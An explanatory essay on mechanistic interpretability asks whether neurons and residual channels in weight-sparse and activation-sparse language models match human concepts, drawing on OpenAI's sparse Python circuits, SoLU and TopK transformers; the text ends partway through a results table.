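# Whether Single Units in Sparse Neural Networks Correspond to Human Concepts, and How to Test It

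## Units, concepts and kinds of sparsity

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, without anyone specifying what they should mean. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how such a network gets from input to output by studying its weights and its activations, which are the values it computes on a given text.

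The parts of a neural network often have no single meaning that a person could name, which makes the network much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. By contrast, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), from a group at OpenAI, examines models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. It reports that the parts behind simple behaviours often include neurons and residual channels that "correspond to natural concepts". The paper uses the phrase "natural concepts" in both its abstract and its body but never defines it. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "correspond" and "concept" mean, and on which parts of the network are being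 discussed.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the Python line `print("hello")`, the OpenAI models treat the opening bracket and quote, `("`, as one token. A transformer holds a vector for each token, 2,048 numbers long in most of the OpenAI experiments. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers looked up from a table, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by reading from it and adding to it.

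Each layer has two blocks, attention and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If h is the stream on entering the layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that the blocks have written so far. Three kinds of single number turn up along the way, and "unit" will do as a word for any of them.

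A residual channel is one coordinate of the residual stream. The same channel runs through all the layers, and its value at the token `("` changes whenever a block writes to it.

A neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the residual channels at one token, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function σ, giving the activation a = σ(w·h′ + b). It then multiplies a by a set of output weights and adds the results to the same token's residual channels. The MLP handles each token separately, so a neuron's activation at `("` depends only on the residual stream at that token.

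Attention is the block that moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors, from the stream at every token. The head scores the current token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the current token's query with their keys, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the tokens' values and writes the result into the current token's stream. An attention channel is one coordinate of a query, a key or a value.

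In one of the OpenAI models, the task is to choose between `")` and `')` at the end of a string. The embedding of `("` marks a double quote in one residual channel, while `('` would use another. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both tokens, so it detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type. In layer 10, an attention head reads the first neuron's output through a key channel and the second's through a value channel. The head's query is a positive constant at the last token of the string, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type there, which raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

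Papers use these words differently. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), which studies the sparse Python model that OpenAI released, calls one dimension of the MLP's output a "neuron", which in the vocabulary above is a write to a residual channel. Gao and colleagues also use "nodes", which are slightly finer than units. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one block's read from or write to a residual channel, so a single residual channel can supply many nodes. Counts of "interpretable neurons" from different papers may therefore refer to different things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, are stricter than most and reserve "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out, called a privileged basis. An MLP has a privileged basis because σ acts on each neuron separately, while an ordinary residual stream has none.

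### Loss and ablation

Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. A model that gives each of two possible quote marks a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues usually require a loss of 0.15 before they accept that part of a model can do a task. A model that gave the right answer a probability of about 86% every time would have that loss.

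Ablating a unit means overwriting its activation with a fixed value and running the model again to see how much the loss or some other output changes. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average over a large body of text. The choice can matter. In the string-closing circuit the query is nearly constant, and when Gao and colleagues froze it at a constant over their whole training distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147, more than five times as much. The loss depends very little on the query's variation and somewhat more on its steady level, which only mean ablation preserves.

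*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classes both as forms of activation patching. In the usual form, the replacement value comes from a second run on altered text. For example, one could take a unit's activation from the run on the single-quoted version of a line and insert it into the run on the double-quoted version.

### Three things called sparsity

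"Sparse" can describe a model's weights, its activations, or the share of the model that a given task needs, and these are easy to confuse. Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI project, distinguishes them in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

Weight sparsity means that most of a model's weights are zero, whatever text it is given. In the sparsest OpenAI models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron in the sparse models has "a few dozen" connections, according to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), whereas a neuron in a dense model of the same width would read from and write to all 2,048 residual channels. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, but they are not weight-sparse because, as Gao and colleagues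 point out, almost all of those weights are nonzero.

Activation sparsity concerns activity on a particular input. Gao's note defines it per feature, with each feature active only occasionally. Engineers tend to impose it per input, with a rule such as TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is a recent example. The two descriptions agree on average but can differ for individual units, since TopK allows one neuron to be active on every token as long as others are active less often. Neither description restricts wiring, so a neuron that fires once in ten thousand tokens may still read from every channel in the residual stream.

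Another kind of sparsity concerns how few parts a task needs. Gao and colleagues measure this by pruning. They mean-ablate as many nodes as they can while holding the task loss at the target, then count the edges (nonzero weights) between the remaining nodes, which form a circuit. The circuit's size depends on both the model and the task, and researchers do not impose it in training. Pruning a dense model in the same way may or may not produce a small circuit. Gao uses "circuit sparsity" for a related but different property, that most features have no connection to most other features. He says this follows from weight sparsity if neurons and residual channels count as the features. A network could have sparse connections throughout and still use thousands of parts to close a string.

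The OpenAI models are sparse in more than one of these ways. Besides the limit on weights, they have a milder rule that keeps only the largest quarter of activations at each node location. *CSP-Atlas* describes the released model by its inactive units and hardly mentions the weights. So if a unit in one of these models is readable, the missing weights may not be the reason.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and sparse autoencoders

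A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated, like the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that interventions on the neuron must affect the model's behaviour on each of the concepts.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions instead of separate axes. Elhage and colleagues propose this as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, because when features outnumber neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

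Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that a network uses superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for models whose own units are hard to read. It is a second, small network, and it learns to rewrite an activation vector x of the original model as

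x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here each d_i is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i on this input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a run that produced 4,096 features. Such a feature is a direction that may involve dozens of neurons, and it is the main alternative to the single unit as the thing to label.

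### Four claims about a unit and a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a "feature" as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It can't be used to test whether neurons match concepts, because it assumes that in a large enough network they do.

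Testing whether a unit corresponds to a concept requires a rule that determines whether the concept is present at each token. Python's grammar provides such a rule for "inside a double-quoted string". This label comes from a residual channel in the string-closing circuit. At the point where the layer 10 attention block writes to it, the channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, both on the task and on general Python code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this channel.

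A unit "fires" when its activation passes some threshold on a stated side of zero. The side matters because both signs can carry meaning. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) found this in the released OpenAI model, where one neuron's activation is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the function name `sorted`.

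With that settled, "this unit corresponds to concept C" can mean any of four things.

1. Sensitivity: when C is present, the unit fires.
2. Specificity: the unit fires only when C is present.
3. Use: the rest of the model uses the unit's activity as a signal of C.
4. Exclusivity: no other unit carries C.

The four claims are logically separate, so a unit can meet a later one while failing an earlier one. They increase in strength only when each is added to the ones before it: sensitivity alone, then sensitivity and specificity, then those two and use, then all four.

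A unit can be sensitive to a concept without being specific to it. A unit that is always active, for example, is sensitive to every concept. Similarly, a unit that is active inside every string, whichever quote mark opened it, will be active inside every double-quoted string, but half of its activations may be in other strings.

Specificity also depends heavily on the activation threshold. Bricken and colleagues tested an SAE feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Of the tokens on which the feature was active at all, 81% were Arabic. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active, so the choice of threshold can make the same feature look unspecific or nearly perfect. They consider specificity more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity. A unit can be specific without being sensitive. For example,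 it might fire only in double-quoted strings longer than fifty characters and so miss all the shorter ones.

Even if the unit tracks double-quoted strings exactly, turning on at the opening quote and off at the close, the model may not use it. If no later block reads the unit, ablating it changes nothing, and the model must close its strings by some other means. The model may also use the unit for something else. For example, if double-quoted strings in the training data held English sentences and single-quoted ones held dictionary keys, later layers could use the unit to make English words more likely, and never to choose the closing quote. Its activity would fit the label on every token, and ablating it would raise the loss, but the model would be using it as a signal of prose. Detecting this requires checking which predictions change under ablation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse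 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the same distinction for single weights. Its measurements cover when a weight is active, "not what it computes once active".

Finally, a unit that the model uses for a concept may not be the only one it uses for that concept. Two residual channels might both record that the string is double-quoted, with later layers adding them together. Increasing either one makes the model favour `")` more, so the model uses both, but if either is removed, the other may be enough to close the string correctly. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal, a chatbot's tendency to turn down requests. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but that does not show that the model represents refusal only there. Bricken and colleagues found more than one feature for Arabic. Their main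 one failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another fired in exactly those places.

Many researchers would not require exclusivity. For a neuron to stand for "blue", Barez and colleagues in effect require it to be strongly active on the word, close to zero otherwise, and able to shift the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Those are the first three claims. The fourth, exclusivity, would also rule out the OpenAI circuit if read literally, because a neuron, a residual channel, a value channel and another residual channel each carry the quote type in turn. A fair version of the claim has to compare units at the same stage of the computation, by checking whether any other channel also holds the quote type at the point where the layer 10 head writes it out.

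## The case that weight-sparse training gives single units a meaning

Gao and colleagues (ICML 2026) expect single units to match concepts in a weight-sparse model because connections are scarce. Suppose m neurons write the type of an opening quote into the residual stream and r later neurons read it. If this information takes up c residual channels, the model needs roughly c(m + r) nonzero weights for it. A dense model has all those weights anyway, so it loses nothing by using fifty channels instead of one. A weight-sparse model can have only a fixed number of nonzero weights, so using fifty channels would take fifty times as many of them and leave fewer for everything else. Training to minimise loss should therefore push it towards one channel per concept, and towards no more neurons per concept than it needs.

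This reasoning applies more to one concept spread over many units than to many concepts sharing one unit. Two concepts can share a channel without using extra weights, but every neuron that reads the channel then picks up both, and telling them apart takes more weights. A model with enough channels can avoid this by giving each concept its own. Scarce connections therefore favour exclusivity (no other unit carries the concept) fairly directly, while specificity (the unit fires only when the concept is present) also depends on having spare channels. This is a reason to make the models wider, which Gao and colleagues do while holding the number of nonzero weights constant.

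SAEs also give researchers features to label, and they work on existing models. But Gao and colleagues object that a circuit made of such features may partly reflect the SAE instead of the model under study. According to notes from a talk on their work, the links between one layer's learned features and the next layer's are also dense, even though few features are active at a time. Some of these links may be interference weights, which exist only because the features' directions overlap. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the big advantage of weight sparsity is that the interactions are certain to be sparse, with no interference weights among them.

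### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have 8 layers and a context of 256 tokens. They were trained only on Python code, about 35 billion tokens generated by two versions of GPT-4. Ten billion of those tokens consist of especially simple and repetitive idioms, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make circuits easier to find in small models. They did not test this by training models without those tokens.

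A training step works as follows.

1. AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the entries furthest from zero and resets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Before the next step the fraction shrinks slightly, until it reaches the target.

Training starts with a fully dense network. In most runs the fraction of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about one in a thousand. A removed connection can return if a large enough update lifts it above the smallest surviving weight, so training selects the connections as well as their strengths. The program also leaves each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, since units with fewer tend to go dead.

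The milder rule for activations keeps those with the largest absolute values. It applies to what each block reads from and writes to the residual stream, so the stream can still be dense. When Gao and colleagues varied this rule, some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much worsened it. They also found that removing more weights concentrates residual activations in a few large values, so the missing weights probably account for some of the sparse activity in these models.

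One part of the model, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, is deliberately left dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in some of the sparse models. Each entry is easy to interpret because it only records how often one token follows another, and the sparse weights no longer have to store this information. But a good deal of simple prediction therefore happens outside the units whose meaning is in question.

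Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly ten million to a billion total parameters. When total size was fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions worse. When the number of nonzero weights was fixed, widening the model made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more ways to place the same number of connections, and fewer connections per unit. The benefit of widening is also what one would expect if concepts have to share channels in narrow models.

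### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks to see which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Each task has two possible answers and pairs of prompts that differ only in what determines the correct one. One task is to continue a loop header with `in` or a colon, depending on whether the loop began with `for` or `while`. Another is to choose `enumerate` or `range`, depending on whether a loop has two variables or one.

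There are far too many subsets of nodes to try them all, so the pruning method learns which to keep. Each node i gets an adjustable number τ_i. If τ_i is positive the node works normally, and otherwise its activation stays at its mean over the training data. An optimiser then adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets the price of a node. An on/off switch has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. A final search finds the number of nodes that just meets the target loss of 0.15.

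Pruning keeps or removes the same nodes for every prompt and token. In their online summary, Gao and colleagues stress that this makes the circuits global, unlike explanations that hold for one input at a time. Pruned models often give badly calibrated probabilities, so the method rescales and shifts their final scores before measuring the loss. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

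They then compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any target loss they tried. When they ablated only a task's circuit, performance on that task fell severely.

The factor of 16 is a ratio of edge counts, so part of it may reflect how the models are wired rather than how many units a behaviour needs. Nearly every possible connection exists in a dense model, so a dense circuit would have many more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three English tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that misrepresent the original model.

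A small circuit could still consist of units that nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues call circuit size a proxy, and they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple. They removed nodes that made almost no difference, described each remaining node, and checked the descriptions with activation patching.

The three circuits come from two models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, the string-closing circuit comes from a 118-million-parameter model, which OpenAI trained with a somewhat older method that used several sparsity levels at once. The other two come from a 475-million-parameter model, which OpenAI has also published separately as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

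### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit described earlier has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The embeddings of `("` and `('` write to residual channels 205 and 207. Neurons 2790 and 863 in the first MLP read these channels and write to channel 985, which detects quotes, and channel 460, which holds the quote type. Head 82 in layer 10 reads both and writes to channel 83.

Units 985 and 460 are called neurons in the paper's text, but in its diagram they are residual channels. This matters for which units have meanings, because the best-known "quote detector neuron" in this work is a coordinate of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis in an ordinary transformer.

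The total of 12 counts nodes as the paper defines them. The MLP reads two channels, uses two neurons and writes two channels, which makes six. The attention block reads two channels, uses a query, a key and a value, and writes one channel, which makes six more.

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this circuit is readable without task data. Its two neurons, query–key channel and value channel have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could go through 41 edges one by one, whereas a single neuron in a dense model with 2,048 residual channels has 4,096.

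The other 32 edges still need an explanation. Some may carry almost nothing, or matter only on rare text. Others may connect these parts to behaviours unrelated to closing strings. Pruning on the string task cannot settle this, because it removes any edge that the task doesn't need. The result therefore supports a claim about what the parts do on this task, and only limits how many other things they could be doing. On general Python code, some but not all of the nodes were exactly monosemantic.

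### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The correct choice depends on how many brackets are open, and Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model computes this in three steps.

The embedding of the token `[` writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. A value channel in layer 2 adds up these channels, so it is active at every opening bracket.

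Next, an attention head averages this value over the context. Its query is zero, so it gives every token the same weight. The head writes the average to residual channel 1249, which the authors interpret as the nesting depth.

Finally, a head in layer 4 turns the nesting depth into a yes-or-no answer. It reads channel 1249 through a query channel, and the query's strength determines whether the tokens in the context can outweigh an attention sink, a fixed extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention without contributing any value. When the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the weight and the head writes very little, but when it is high enough, the head writes to channel 1079, which marks the list as nested.

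An average is an awkward way to count. If b of the n tokens so far are opening brackets, and each has the value v, a plain average gives bv/n. A flat list after 20 tokens and a list with two opening brackets after 40 tokens would then look the same. The talk notes on the work by Gao and colleagues explain how a sink can help. If the sink weighs as much as s ordinary tokens, the output becomes

bv / (n + s)

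and changes more slowly with length. Taking s = 100, the figure the notes use as an illustration, the flat list gives v/120, or 0.0083v, and the nested one gives 2v/140, or 0.0143v. A threshold between them will separate the two. But after 200 tokens the nested list gives only 2v/300, or 0.0067v, which is lower than the flat list gave.

#### Two predicted failures

The mechanism suggests two ways to make the model fail, and Gao and colleagues tried both.

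The head counts opening brackets anywhere in the context, including those unrelated to the list, so an unmatched `[` in an earlier line should make a flat list look nested. One test prompt had an unmatched `[` in a code comment with an instruction not to get distracted, followed by an ordinary flat list of numbers. The model closed the list with `]]`.

The average also shrinks as the context grows, so a long nested list should eventually look flat to the model. In tests on lists of up to about 70 elements, the full, unpruned model began to choose `]` on the longer ones. The activation of channel 1249 fell over the same range, from a little under 0.3 to about 0.1. The paper's term for this effect is context dilution.

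These results are better evidence than a label written after looking at a unit's activations, because several labels will usually fit the same examples. On short, tidy code, for example, "nesting depth" and "share of opening brackets in the context" rise and fall together, but they differ on a flat list that follows a stray bracket and on a very long nested list. In both cases, the averaging account predicts a mistake that a true depth counter would not make. This prediction could easily have been wrong, for instance if another part of the model had been tracking closing brackets.

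The same evidence counts against the paper's label, "nesting depth". A unit that stood for nesting depth would not change because of a bracket in a comment or a longer list. Channel 1249 seems to hold something closer to the density of opening brackets, which the model uses as a substitute for depth. Programmers have a term for nesting depth but not for this density, so the channel is an example of a unit that has a clear function but only approximately matches a *natural* concept.

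The dilution test is less specific to channel 1249 than it looks. Gao and colleagues found the same failure in dense models of similar ability, and they reasonably take this as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. But it also means that a model can fail this way without having a channel 1249. In the sparse model, the channel's activation and the probability of the right answer both decline as the list gets longer, but so would many other quantities. One could test whether the channel is responsible by restoring it to its short-list value while the model reads a long list, and checking whether the model predicts `]]` again.

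The circuit is also less complete than the one for strings. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The authors treat the omitted parts as redundant, partly based on a test in which they replaced one write to channel 1249 with a scaled copy of another. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without task data.

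### Tracking the type of a variable

The last of the three tasks begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Several lines later the variable `current` appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

Gao and colleagues believe that two attention heads do this in sequence. Soon after the assignment, head 73 in layer 4 copies the embedding of `current` into the residual stream at the `set()` or `""` token. That token then carries a type and the variable's name. When `current` comes up later, head 26 in layer 6 uses the name as its query, matches it to the token that carries the same name as a key, and copies the type from that token.

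This explanation mainly describes the route the information takes and relies less on single units. The second head matches the name using three query–key channels together and moves the answer through two value channels. The authors describe the result as only partially interpretable and do not give each channel a separate meaning, so the explanation does not identify a single unit that stands for "`current` is a set". The variable also has the same name in every prompt, so the experiment does not show that these channels would work for other names.

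The authors report how many edges join the parts they describe to the rest of the model.

| Circuit | Parts described | Edges to the rest of the model | Readable without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | The authors are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, and 1,217 more for omitted parts | Likely difficult |
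| Type of a variable | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | May be difficult |

The string circuit has about 10 edges per part, the bracket circuit 47 and the variable circuit 14. The variable circuit does not have many more edges per part than the string circuit, yet the authors are much less sure of it. Having few connections therefore helps but is not enough. It also matters whether each part does something that can be described separately.

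Relying on task data limits what researchers can conclude about a unit's meaning. If they can identify a channel as a depth counter only by feeding the model lists and pruning away everything else, they have learned only what the channel does for lists. To say what it means in general, they would have to account for its other edges. Of the three circuits, only the one for strings has few enough other edges for that to look practical.

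### Carrying an edit into a dense model

Besides studying sparse models on their own, Gao and colleagues tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with a pair of maps called a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest activations, and a linear decoder does the reverse. A bridge is therefore much like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

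The training has three aims besides ordinary prediction. The first is for the bridges to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's. The second is for the output to match the original dense model's when the dense model runs the first few layers and the sparse model runs the rest. The third is for the output to match when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. The hybrid runs matter because activations can resemble each other without being usable in the same way.

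Once the bridges work, a change to one sparse channel corresponds to a change in the dense model. If the channel has activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on the paired prompt, the edit adds

α(a′ − a)d

to the dense model's stream at each token. Here d is the direction that the bridge associates with the channel, after a correction for scale, and α runs from 0 for no edit to 1 for a full one.

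This was tried with a four-layer dense model on two tasks. In the first, the models were given a double-quoted string. Moving a sparse channel that classifies the quote type towards its single-quote value steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. The second task was to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The sparse channel for this task is strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Moving it towards its `while` value raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply.

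The edit changes a direction in the dense model, generally one that involves many channels at once. So the experiment does not show that the dense model has a quote-type unit. It fits better with the view that dense models spread the same information across channels and that a sparse model can supply a readable coordinate for it. The researchers report only two examples, picked the channels by hand, and call the results preliminary.

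A successful edit also doesn't show that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps as the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that the two kinds of model are alike, since they tend to do well or badly on the same tokens. The talk notes on their work give the correlation between the two models' losses on individual tokens as 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models with different random starting points. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

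*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares sparse and dense circuits more directly, with mixed results. It takes trained dense models, including GPT-2, and trains them further to make their attention sparse. In GPT-2, the sparse circuits overlapped with the original ones by about 40–50% across tasks. The paper concludes that the extra training reorganises the computation instead of merely removing its unimportant parts. The method differs from bridges, which train the sparse model to match the dense one at every layer, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a readable sparse circuit already existed in the dense model.

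### Limits and cost

Gao and colleagues write that concepts in their models are still "smeared across a number of nodes" that also have other functions, especially in the harder tasks, so not every unit has one meaning. This happens much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be the better solution, in which case some of it would remain however long the models were trained. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels where SAEs often have millions of features. Scale alone has a reasonable chance of fixing the problem only if the second reason is right.

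Even a unit that seems to have one subject may need more than an on/off label. The strength of channel 1249's activation carries information, and reducing nodes to two values preserved performance on some tasks but hurt it on others. The paper also acknowledges that its circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness than mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens improved the models' predictions but generally made the pruned circuits larger. They also could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their survey a year later. The evidence for meaningful units therefore comes from models that are small by current standards and were trained only on Python.

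The main practical obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, the fast circuits mostly multiply by zero. Training takes further computation because calculating the weight updates still involves dense matrices, and because the models start dense and become sparse gradually.

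Better software could narrow the efficiency gap between scattered and dense weights, but Gao and colleagues argue that no hardware will close it, since each scattered weight needs its own route to the place where the chip uses it. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. In their online summary, they hope for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. In the paper, they also propose bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on one narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, to avoid the compute needed to cover everything else.

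Getting sparse connections may take less training if one starts from an existing dense model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W of such a model by a product AB of two sparse matrices. In a test on GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights, and then fine-tuned those weights. The loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained sparse from the start with about as many nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.88 billion, though the smaller number excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2 originally.

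The comparison also produced a less favourable result for training sparse models from scratch. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuit in the sparse-trained model did little or no harm, whereas Gao and colleagues found that removing their circuits severely damaged performance. Yan and colleagues trained on English web text, did not use the activation rule, and ranked units by an estimate of their effect instead of learning a mask. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, or the model may never have been good at the two tasks. Still, the result shows that the findings on Python do not automatically hold in other settings.

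The method that needs less compute also changes what counts as a unit. Yan and colleagues split each matrix into two, A and B, which adds new coordinates between them, and these coordinates are the units. They have few connections, and researchers can ablate them one at a time, but they are not neurons or residual channels of GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also caution against treating every one as monosemantic.

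## The case from models with few active neurons

One can also make a network sparse by limiting how many neurons are active at once, rather than how many connections each neuron has. Suppose a layer has thousands of neurons but only eight can be active on any token. The layer can't represent a concept with fifty neurons at once, so each active neuron has to carry more of the meaning by itself. Sharing a neuron between unrelated concepts also does more harm. A neuron pushes the residual stream in the same direction whichever concept activated it. In a dense layer, other active neurons can cancel the part that doesn't apply, but seven others are much less able to. The layer also has to be wide, because representing concepts without shared neurons takes more neurons.

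### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a soft version of this limit. They replaced the MLP's usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x holds the values of all the layer's neurons before the nonlinearity, and softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. SoLU multiplies each value by its own weight, so large values suppress small ones: (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A pattern concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore has a reason to put a feature on a single neuron.

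Elhage and colleagues trained models of 1 to 64 layers with and without SoLU and looked at 60 neurons from each. Some of them evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading text where it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters, SoLU raised the share only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons. They don't know why, but suggest that neurons in larger models may stand for more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

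SoLU alone hurt the models' text prediction about as much as shrinking them by 30–50%. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU removed this loss in performance but also undid some of SoLU's effect. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, which removes differences in overall size. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread over many neurons can therefore have low activations after SoLU and be scaled back up by LayerNorm.

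Elhage and colleagues suspect that this "smuggling" explains at least part of the recovered performance. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded. If they are right, some of the model's features are now harder to find, because people inspect the activations from before the LayerNorm. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues also became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

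### A hard limit of eight neurons

A layer can also set most neurons to exactly zero and leave out the LayerNorm. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina do this with an MLP that computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The matrix V_in gives each neuron its input, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. The output is a sum of at most K columns of V_out, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so no later step can recover anything from the discarded neurons.

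Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels. The models have 1 to 64 times as many neurons per layer as residual channels, and K, the number of neurons allowed to be active per token, is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The main model has 32 times as many neurons as channels, or 8,192 per layer, and K = 8, so about one neuron in a thousand is active on a given token. According to a curve fitted to all 35 models, reducing K from 64 to 8 does not increase the loss if the layers also become about 2.3 times wider.

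To measure how readable the neurons are, they sampled 100 from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron based on the text that activated it most. It then used only the description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. The neuron was active in half of them. The score is the share of correct guesses, so chance gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
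|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
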